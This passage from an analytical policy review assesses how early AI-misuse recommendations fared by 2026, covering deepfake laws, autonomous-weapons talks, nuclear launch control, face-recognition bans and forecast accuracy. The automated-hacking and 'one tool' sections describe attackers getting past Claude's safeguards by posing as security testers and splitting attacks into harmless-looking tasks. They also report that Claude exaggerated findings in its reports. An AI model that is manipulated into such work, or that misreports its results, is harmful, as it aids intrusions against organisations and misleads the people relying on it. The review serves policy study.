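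The claim is much more accurate about the strength of the laws. Congress made sexual deepfakes a crime but has passed no comparable law on political ones. The EU bans nudification tools but only requires political deepfakes to be labelled, and the maximum fine for breaking the ban is more than twice the maximum for failing to label. Laws to protect elections have also fared worse in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a broader 2024 California law on free-speech grounds, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued.

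Sympathy for victims may be only part of the reason for these laws. European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the ban's negotiators, who said that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". Legislators could also build on existing offences, since nearly every American state already punished people who published real intimate photographs without consent, whereas a law on political deepfakes restricts the kind of speech that American courts protect most. Sexual images were also by far the most common harm, if Deeptrace's count is even roughly right. All three explanations would lead to the same laws, so this record cannot show how much each one mattered.

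### Verdicts and influence

| Remedy | Who asked for it | State in early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on detecting and countering forgery | Allen and Chan | US research law of 2020; guidance from both agencies | Adopted |
| Detection tools on by default | Chessen | Some platforms label some AI media automatically | Partly adopted |
| Signed provenance | Allen and Chan, as an example | An industry standard, in a minority of cameras and phones | Partly adopted |
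| Signing that is optional and can be anonymous | WITNESS | The C2PA standard allows both | Adopted |
| Commission on rules for altered media and other subjects | Chessen | Congress never created it | Not adopted |
| Compulsory labels on generated media | A question for Chessen's commission | Duties in the EU, China and some other places | Partly adopted |
| Bots must identify themselves | Walsh; Wu; a question from Brundage and colleagues | A broad duty in the EU, narrower ones in California | Partly adopted |
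| Legal protection for platforms only if they take reasonable steps | Chesney and Citron | Section 230 stands; a removal duty for intimate images only | Partly adopted |
| Liability for harmful forgeries | Chesney and Citron, among other remedies | Strong for sexual images, patchy for elections | Partly adopted |

The best evidence of influence is for WITNESS, whose staff joined the C2PA's work and helped lead its group on harms the standard might cause. Brundage and colleagues cannot have prompted California's bot law, because Senator Robert Hertzberg had introduced the bill before they published. The European duty on chatbots has a closer forerunner in the April 2019 recommendation by the Commission's own expert group that AI systems should not pass themselves off as human.

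Citron plausibly influenced the laws about sexual images, but mostly through other work. She helps lead the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigned for laws against non-consensual intimate images for years before deepfakes existed. The organisation welcomed the new federal crime in the TAKE IT DOWN Act but opposed the 48-hour removal rule, which it thought people would abuse.

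## Bans on autonomous weapons and face recognition

Most laws on forged media punish particular uses of software or require them to be labeled, but the software itself stays legal. Two other campaigns of the period wanted governments to stop a use of AI altogether. One opposed weapons that choose their own targets, and the other opposed face recognition, which identifies people by comparing their faces with stored photographs.

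People often use "ban" for three kinds of rule. A ban forbids a use with no end date. A moratorium forbids it for a fixed period, or until something happens, such as a parliament passing a law. A use restriction permits it under certain conditions, such as the police getting a warrant first. The difference can determine how long a rule lasts, because a ban stays in force until its opponents win its repeal, whereas a moratorium with an end date lapses unless its supporters win a second vote.

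### Meaningful human control

The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted to ban only "offensive" autonomous weapons. Their example was a small armed helicopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people choose the targets. The word "offensive" also left room for ships' anti-missile guns, which have been able to fire automatically for decades.

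Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It was meant to rule out a person pressing a button without a real idea of what will happen next. The harder cases involve weapons such as the loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles an area and then dives at a target. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an American destroyer in the Red Sea launches one towards a suspected hostile vessel. The software identifies and tracks the vessel and any boats near it, and an operator decides whether to attack.

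Nearly everyone would say that the operator controls the weapon if she studies the video, checks for fishing boats and then approves the attack. But she might instead mark out a stretch of sea, tell the weapon to hit any fast boat there in the next half-hour and turn to other work. She would then have chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, but nobody would have looked at the boat that the weapon hits. Or she might approve every target herself, but have only 20 seconds for each because the software proposes so many. According to the same article, Israeli officers often had about that long to check each person whom a system called Lavender had picked out in Gaza. An operator who formally makes each decision in this way may still know less about what she is attacking than one who picked an empty stretch of sea.

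The United Nations expert group on the subject, the GGE on LAWS, included a draft definition in its *Rolling text* (2025) that covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This covers the second version of the example but not the third. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the text to guarantee that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission, and that somebody can deactivate it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) put more weight on whether users understand how the system works. The second operator might pass all of these tests if she knew the weapon well and could call it back. The phrase has been a good slogan partly because people who disagree about her case can all support it.

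### Talks that any state can stop

The 2015 letter had no addressee, but governments were already discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. States add protocols to the convention, each with rules for one kind of weapon. One of the five protocols bans lasers designed to blind people, and states agreed on it in 1995, before any army was known to have used such lasers in battle. The newest protocol dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

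The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, according to Al-Monitor (2026), so the letter cannot have started the talks. In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies wrote directly to the members and implored them to protect people from these weapons, but did not explicitly ask for a ban.

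Progress was slow. In 2019 the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans stay responsible for what a weapon does. From 2024 its task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted those elements on 4 September 2026. American and Russian delegates had first removed some safeguards from the draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays *Washington Post* reporting.

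Supporters of a treaty then tried to move from the elements to negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year (Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). In a committee of the UN General Assembly on 29 October, 163 countries voted for the CCW to advance to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained.

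That vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution mentioned only "an instrument", which need not be binding. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. At the conference, the group recorded 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one (Jurist). The group has reasons to count generously, but the objectors were a small minority on any of these figures.

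The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years or so, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but he reports specific changes of wording.

| When | What the proposed mandate offered |
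|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations on a treaty, with a draft protocol by 2028 |
| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| That night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| 21 November, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

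The members accepted the last version. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide only at the end whether it should be a binding protocol. Under the previous mandate, the experts were listing the elements of an instrument rather than writing one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the change a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). The new mandate is a small advance, and any member can still block the next step.

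### The case against a treaty

Russia and the United States both opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, but diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept (Bot Mutiny, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026). Le Poidevin reported in September that India and Turkey also preferred guidelines to a treaty (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026).

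Accounts of France's and Germany's positions conflict. Both were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A month later the same site, again summarising the *Guardian*, listed them among the countries that resisted a new law. They may have been willing to negotiate but hoped for a mild result.

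The United States argues that international humanitarian law already requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, all of which require human judgement. In its view, how much judgement is enough depends on the weapon and the setting. A system that shoots down drones over an empty sea may need less supervision than a loitering munition over a city, so no fixed standard would suit both. The Pentagon's rule, in force since 2012, therefore calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the talks, also argued that autonomy can help armies comply with the law.

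American officials also feared that a treaty would restrict only the countries that obeyed it, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. This is probably their best argument. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could let a piloted drone find its own targets, so a country that complied with the treaty would have trouble checking whether its enemy had.

Russia's reasons overlap with these. It accepts that commanders must answer for lethal force but believes each state should decide what form human control takes, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). It also claims that autonomous weapons can be more precise than tired or frightened soldiers. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the expert group that words such as "control" should not create new legal standards or imply that a person must supervise a weapon constantly.

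Russian operators in Ukraine have deliberately hunted civilians with small drones, which seems to weaken the claim about precision. But the operators fully controlled those drones through a fibre-optic cable that nobody could jam, so a treaty requiring human control would have permitted them. The attacks were also already illegal. Gaza is a better example for supporters of a treaty, because each target there came to be approved so hurriedly that "appropriate" judgement meant very little.

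No ban on offensive autonomous weapons has been adopted. A ban would still be relevant, because activists report that drones have struck targets independently only in some instances and that armies have not deployed such drones widely. The Pentagon has also resisted restricting the weapons by contract. When Anthropic wanted their agreement to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute's article on the American position.

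### Nuclear launch decisions

The narrower request that humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons has done better. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A system that acted on such reports by itself could start a war nobody wanted. Early writers on AI mostly described this danger without recommending action. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research organisation, warned in April 2018 that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040. The clearest request came in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

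The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in Peru on 16 November 2024, the first time American and Chinese leaders had publicly agreed on it. According to the American side, Donald Trump and Xi also discussed human control over autonomous weapons in November 2026, though the United States remained reluctant to accept a treaty.

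The request has been partly adopted. The 2024 statement is one sentence of political agreement, with no inspections or penalties, and Russia has made no comparable joint statement. The statement also allows AI to be used to analyse the radar and satellite data a president would rely on, so a human could make the decision based on a machine's mistake. The promise was easy for governments to make, since few leaders want to give up their power over nuclear weapons. The commission's advice may have influenced the American position, but American commanders had long insisted on human control.

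### Three requests about face recognition

Campaigners objected to face recognition for two reasons. The first was bias, because the software made more mistakes with some people, especially dark-skinned women. The second was that officials could use accurate software to track protesters or immigrants, which is misuse if they intend to harm them. Improving the software's accuracy addresses the first objection but makes the second more pressing.

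The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) discovered in May 2018 that Amazon was selling its Rekognition face recognition software to the police. The ACLU and nearly 40 other groups demanded that Amazon stop supplying governments. In July the ACLU used Rekognition to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 police photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default setting and that the police should use a stricter one. The ACLU and its local allies also asked city councils to ban city agencies from using face recognition.

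AI Now's report of December 2018 called for strict regulation of face recognition. A year later the institute asked governments and businesses for a moratorium on its use in sensitive social and political settings until researchers had studied the risks and adequate rules existed. It also asked regulators to ban "affect recognition", software that claims to read emotions from faces, in important decisions about people's lives.

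In December 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed laws to restrict the use of face recognition. They would require notices where cameras identify people, independent tests for accuracy and bias, and human review of important decisions. The police would need a court order to follow a particular person through public places, except in an emergency. Microsoft sold face recognition, so these rules would have let it keep a market that a ban would have closed.

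### City bans and company moratoria

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 on 14 May 2019 to ban city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. San Francisco was the first big American city to do so. The police said they had stopped testing the technology in 2017, so the ban changed little for them. Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed that year, Boston in 2020 and Minneapolis in 2021. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

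The companies acted after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020. The protests that followed made it embarrassing to sell face recognition to the police, though the technology had played no part in the killing. IBM announced on 8 June that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year to give Congress time to legislate. The next day Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law governing it. Congress passed no such law, and Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021.

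These promises took well-known companies out of the market, but specialist firms such as NEC and Idemia kept selling face recognition to the police, as did Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the web. IBM itself took a British government contract in 2023 for a system that includes face matching.

Several of the public rules did not last either. California's three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023. Virginia barred most local police from using the technology in 2021 and allowed it again a year later, on conditions that included an accuracy test. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 but let police use it to investigate violent crimes from 2022, after murders rose sharply. The *Washington Post* found in 2025 that New Orleans officers had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, outside the rules the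 council had set. San Francisco kept its ban, but its police several times had agencies elsewhere run searches for them.

In March 2020 Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, passed a face recognition law that resembled Smith's proposals for the company's preferred rules. It required testing, human review and a warrant for continuous surveillance. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft at the time. This is some of the strongest evidence of influence for any measure of the period, though it concerns a company with a commercial interest. The ACLU opposed the law because it preferred a moratorium.

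### What the EU prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited a list of practices since 2 February 2025. Legislators later added nudification apps to the list. Most of the original prohibitions are narrower than their names suggest.

| Prohibited practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
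| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or character | Must lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases by indiscriminate copying from the web or security cameras | None |
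| Reading emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data |
| Live face recognition by the police in public places | Three purposes, with authorisation |

Under the last prohibition, the police may still use live face recognition to look for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to find suspects in a fixed list of serious crimes. A member state must pass a law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. By the definitions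 above, this is closer to a use restriction than to a ban.

The act classes police searches of recorded footage as high-risk but does not prohibit them. It does not apply to national security or the military. In March 2025 Hungary let its police use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. Lawyers and campaigners argued that this broke the new rule. Part of the dispute was whether searching photographs soon after a march counts as "live".

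### Police use in late 2026

Police use of face recognition has grown in countries without such a rule. British forces scan crowds from vans and compare the faces with watch lists, and in January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of vans from 10 to 50. Officers in South Wales can also check a person's face with a phone. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people they selected for these checks in 2025 but only about 7% of the population, according to *Guardian* figures cited in Bot Mutiny. The comparison is imperfect because the people officers meet on patrol are not a representative sample of residents. Police inspectors warned that some investigators did not know they should treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence.

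In the United States, immigration officers began scanning faces in the street in 2025 with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. A city cannot forbid federal officers to use the app, so San Francisco's ban does not protect its residents from these scans.

| Request | Made by | State in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should stop selling to governments | ACLU and allies | Amazon and Microsoft limit American police use; specialist firms do not | Partly adopted |
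| City agencies should not use it | ACLU and allies | Bans in a minority of American cities, some of them weakened | Partly adopted |
| Halt it in sensitive settings until adequate rules exist | AI Now | Live police use mostly prohibited in the EU; no general halt in Britain or the United States | Partly adopted |
| Ban emotion recognition in important decisions | AI Now | Prohibited in the EU at work and in education | Partly adopted |
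| Require notices, tests, human review and court orders | Microsoft | Law in Washington State; some of the same duties elsewhere | Partly adopted |

AI Now's influence is hard to separate from that of the ACLU and dozens of local groups. San Francisco passed its ban seven months before AI Now called for a halt in its report, so the report cannot have prompted the ban.

### Does the voting rule explain the difference?

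Campaigners against autonomous weapons often blame the CCW's consensus rule for their failure, and the success of some face recognition bans seems to support them. Set out in full, the explanation runs as follows:

1. In both campaigns, most members of the body that had to decide wanted new limits.
2. In both, at least one member objected.
3. One objector can stop a decision in the CCW, but not in a city council, a state legislature or the EU.
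4. If the voting rules had been the other way round, the results would have been too.

The first premise is true if "limits" can mean something milder than a ban. The second and third are also true of the city bans. If San Francisco had required consensus, Catherine Stefani, the only supervisor who voted no, would have stopped the ordinance.

The EU is a less clear example. A law like the AI Act needs the support of only a qualified majority of governments, but all 27 approved it, so a unanimity rule might not have stopped it. Still, a government that can be outvoted can't bargain as hard. France wanted more freedom for its police, and with a veto it might have held out for wider exceptions.

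The fourth premise is the weakest. A council's decision binds its police department even without the department's consent, but a protocol to the CCW binds only the states that join it. Majority voting in Geneva would probably have produced negotiations and perhaps a treaty, but it could not have made Russia or the United States sign. The consensus rule therefore explains the lack of a treaty text much better than it explains why the main military powers have accepted no binding limits.

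Military value explains the second point more directly. The states that objected most strongly include leading developers of these weapons, while none of the seven that led the push for negotiations is a leading military power. But Ukraine, which depends on drones to survive, and China were both reportedly willing to consider a new protocol. China gives up little by this support, because it has proposed banning only weapons that nobody could switch off once launched, which few generals would want.

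Visible victims are a weaker explanation for the restrictions. San Francisco passed its ban before the public knew of anyone in the United States wrongly arrested because of face recognition. The first widely reported case, that of Robert Williams in Detroit, became public in June 2020, after IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had made their announcements. Floyd's death did influence the companies, but as a reason to distrust the police in general. Reports in 2026 of civilians killed by autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not soften Russia's position. Whether victims can vote against the people who decide may matter more than whether they are visible.

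The explanation that fits the widest range of cases is how much a rule burdens whoever has to obey it. San Francisco's police had already stopped testing face recognition, and IBM gave up a business that was small for a company of its size. New Orleans reversed its ban when crime made the ban seem too burdensome. The EU kept exceptions for terrorism and serious crime, where police value the technology most. The voting rule cannot explain these differences, since the same kind of majority that passed the bans in New Orleans and Virginia also weakened them. But the burden alone does not explain why 163 votes in New York led to so little in Geneva three weeks later. The burden and the voting rule probably both mattered, but two campaigns are too few to measure how much each contributed.

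Treaties made outside the CCW suggest what would happen without the veto. In May 1996 the convention's members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing states to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and 122 states signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway led similar talks that produced a treaty on cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

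The landmine treaty still had effects. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and even the United States used almost none for decades, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty also shows again that support for a ban depends on what states must give up. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, left in 2025 and early 2026 because they thought they might need mines. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than a ban on mines, which are easy to recognise, because a drone's autonomy can be a software setting.

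The states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could have left the CCW at any time since 2014. They stayed largely because they wanted the military powers to take part, so accepting the veto was partly their choice. If they now made a treaty among themselves, the ban would count as partly adopted even if Russia and the United States did not join.

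## Which threats the reports foresaw and which they missed

Each recommendation in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* depended on a guess about who would attack whom, and with what. If the guess was wrong, the advice could become irrelevant even where people followed it. Brundage and colleagues set out their guesses as scenarios for the five years to early 2023, which ranged from single sentences to short stories with named characters.

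The scenarios are hard to score. Brundage and colleagues did not present them as definitive forecasts and gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident. Many scenarios are also so broad that anyone looking for the best documented match will usually find one, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

Reported incidents undercount the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that victims of AI fraud and abuse often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear. Prevented harm also goes unrecorded. Brundage and colleagues thought that Reddit and other websites had slowed the spread of deepfakes by cracking down on them, but nobody can count how many videos this prevented. If a scenario did not come true, the forecast may have been wrong, or people may have heeded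 the warning and prevented it.

### Phishing and imitated voices

In one of the stories, Jackie manages a company's security robot and likes model trains. An AI system identifies the hobby from her online profile, and criminals send her an infected model train brochure that steals her password.

Researchers showed within the five years that AI-written phishing could work. In 2021 staff at Singapore's Government Technology Agency sent phishing emails to 200 colleagues, and the emails written with GPT-3 got more clicks than the ones written by people. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues automated the whole process, including research on each target. 54% of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary spam. Only about 100 people took part, so the equal click rates for AI and the experts are approximate.

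It is harder to say when criminals caught up, because an email doesn't show whether a machine wrote it. Bengio and colleagues think AI very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one of the best documented campaigns, in which a Russian espionage group used AI to set up web addresses, send the emails and watch for victims who responded. The group attacked or planned to attack more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

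Brundage and colleagues also suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect, translated the replies and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the drafts. One of the existing defences listed in the 2018 report, users who could spot a poorly written phishing email, is now out of date.

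Voice imitation appeared when the reports expected it. In 2019 a British energy company paid out about €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like the head of its German parent company. The company's insurer blamed AI software, though nobody published a recording that would prove it. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Brundage and colleagues thought that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pass for another person in a video chat. In February 2024, a year after the period their forecast covered, Hong Kong police said an employee had paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of colleagues.

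### Automated hacking

In early 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no documented attack that used AI. They cited a survey at a large security conference in which 62% of respondents expected such an attack within a year. As far as public evidence shows, their prediction was several years too early.

The best documented case dates from September 2025, when Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. In a typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours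 mapping a network, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Claude later sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies.

The group attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

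By September 2026 Anthropic had seen criminals, political activists and lone individuals working the same way. One criminal group used AI agents for nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote it until they no longer did. Brundage and colleagues had predicted this technique quite precisely, expecting attackers to make many variants of a program and use security tools' results to pick the best.

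*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was less accurate about automated hacking. In its story, eastern European gangs spread a program called WannaLaugh to hundreds of millions of devices and make tens of millions of people pay €300 each. The criminals in Anthropic's cases mostly stole companies' customer records and threatened to publish them. The gangs in the story also take "a year or two" to get the defenders' methods. By 2026 open-weight models were catching up with the leading models faster than that, though their release is not evidence that any gang was using them.

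Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users now stood out for how they coordinated AI agents rather than for their technical skill. About two thirds of the accounts used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These figures cover only users whom one company caught. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether AI had increased the total number or severity of attacks, partly because defenders had become better at detecting them.

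### Drones and other machines

The physical scenarios fit later events least well. Drones spread, but mostly with human pilots. Belfield, who co-wrote the 2018 report, looked back at it in *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* and pointed to two early signs. The Venezuelan government said that someone had tried to kill its president with drones, and British police failed for days to deal with a drone at Gatwick airport. Belfield thought the Venezuelan claim was most likely propaganda, and neither attack would have needed AI.

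The killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020 more closely resembled the story of the cleaning robot and the finance minister. The *New York Times* reported that an Israeli team had used a remote-controlled machine gun whose software corrected its aim. In 2021 United Nations investigators described drones in Libya that could attack without a link to their operators. Intelligence services and armed forces were behind these cases, whereas the 2018 scenarios were mostly about terrorists and other individuals with cheap commercial equipment.

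Brundage and colleagues saw drone makers as a useful point of control, because one Chinese company, DJI, had about 70% of the consumer market. Software that kept drones away from airports was already in use. Drone makers can still restrict flights this way, but in January 2025 DJI replaced most of its blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

### Propaganda and elections

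The political scenarios included forged videos of leaders, personalized messages to voters in swing districts, and bots that bury real information under noise. Chessen had made similar predictions in 2017.

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, which made the year a good test of these predictions. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Biden still won it, and regulators fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. In December, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, largely because of a campaign on TikTok. The intelligence services emphasised the campaign's use of coordinated accounts and paid influencers, which do not require AI.

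Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. The true share may be higher, because the people who flag content can miss good forgeries, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with a flood of AI-generated misinformation.

Later operations look more like the scenarios. In 2026 Anthropic removed a commercial service that used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The service used about a thousand fake accounts on X, but Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread to real communities. Before Moldova's September 2025 parliamentary election, a former editor at a Russian state outlet used Claude to write articles and spread invented claims about the president. The one post that Anthropic could match exactly to Claude's output had about 2,000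 views, and the president's party kept its majority.

AI can persuade people who are paying attention. In the largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, with almost 77,000 participants, conversations with AI models shifted agreement with political statements by about 12 percentage points. But a propagandist, unlike a researcher, first has to find an audience. Reaching people often costs more than writing the message, and AI has mainly made the writing cheaper. This is probably why the technology, which arrived roughly as predicted, has had little measurable effect on elections so far.

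### Surveillance

Avinash, another fictional character in the 2018 report, complains online about his government and buys smoke bombs for a protest. The next day a police officer tells him that a "predictive civil disruption system" has identified him as a threat.

Something like this was already happening in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. According to official documents that journalists published in 2019, a police data system there flagged more than 24,000 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent over 15,000 of them to detention camps. It is unclear how far the system relied on machine learning rather than simple rules.

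Brundage and colleagues expected AI to help states analyze surveillance data that they had too few staff to read. Anthropic's cases from 2026 support this. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups used to need many teams of analysts, but a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks.

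The forecast that authoritarian governments would misuse AI was perhaps the report's most accurate, but it led to few useful recommendations. Most of the advice was for people who wanted to prevent misuse, and these governments were the ones doing it. Brundage and colleagues admitted that stopping them would be even harder than protecting public debate in democracies.

| Threat | Main attacker in the 2018 report | Attacker in the best documented cases | Timing |
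|---|---|---|---|
| Automated phishing | Criminals | Spies | Trials on time; documented campaigns late |
| Imitated voices | Fraudsters and propagandists | Fraudsters; a political consultant | On time |
| Automated hacking | Organised crime | A state-sponsored group, then criminals | Two to three years late |
| Drones and robots | Terrorists and lone attackers | Armed forces and intelligence services | In another form |
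| Generated propaganda | Various political groups | State media and commercial contractors | Partly on time, with less effect |
| Mass surveillance | Authoritarian states | Authoritarian states and their contractors | Already happening |

### One tool for many crimes

The 2018 scenarios mostly use a different program for each attack, such as one to find software flaws, another to recognise faces and a third to write messages. In Anthropic's 2026 report, spies, thieves, propagandists and police all used the same few chat models. Brundage and colleagues imagined chatbots that would win a victim's trust, but not one that would also write code, translate messages and plan work for the attacker. They came closest in their conclusion, where they suggested that powerful systems might have a "just add your own goals" property in the longer term. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about three months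 before the end of the five-year period their report covered.

Central access to AI models matters much more than it seemed to in 2018, because many kinds of attacker depend on a few hosted models, and the companies that run those models can watch for all of these attackers at once. This dependence also gives criminals a new reason to steal access. One group stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

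An attacker can also get a chat model's help by lying to it, a weakness that the 2018 report did not list. The report covered poisoned training data, images altered to fool a classifier, and flaws in a system's goals. The Chinese group needed none of these, because it could persuade Claude to help by telling it a false story. Red teaming remained good advice, but testers had to learn to lie to a model as well as attack its software.

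### Biological weapons

None of the 2018 report's scenarios has an attacker using AI to make a pathogen, and its chapter on physical security is mostly about robots. The report discusses biology several times as a source of lessons about governing dangerous research. Brundage and colleagues praised the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to early genetic engineering, and the later debate about publishing experiments that make organisms more dangerous. They also listed biological engineering among dual-use technologies.

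A warning came in 2022, within the reports' five-year horizon, when researchers at a drug company reported that trivial changes could make a program designed to avoid toxic molecules search for them instead. Chat models made the worry much more serious. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which one of OpenAI's models did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

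How much the models would help is less certain. Early trials found little or no advantage over an internet search. A more recent trial found a substantial advantage, but it used harmless tasks as stand-ins for the dangerous ones. A novice would still need equipment, restricted materials and practical skill. The concern is no longer purely theoretical, however, because Anthropic lists biological misuse among the seven kinds of activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

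Pre-publication risk assessment has become more relevant as a result. It suits specialised biological models better than it suited GPT-2. Many of these models come from academic researchers, the recommendation's original audience, and their universities and research institutes usually let anyone download them. A survey of 375 biological AI tools, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that only 3% had any safeguards. The report made no recommendation about checking orders for synthetic DNA before a company fills them, another defence that many specialists now favour.

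### Sexual images

Brundage and colleagues noticed deepfake pornography while finishing the report and gave it one paragraph. They treated it as an early sign that people would stop trusting video and as proof that websites could slow the spread of a harmful technique, but they did not discuss the women in the videos.

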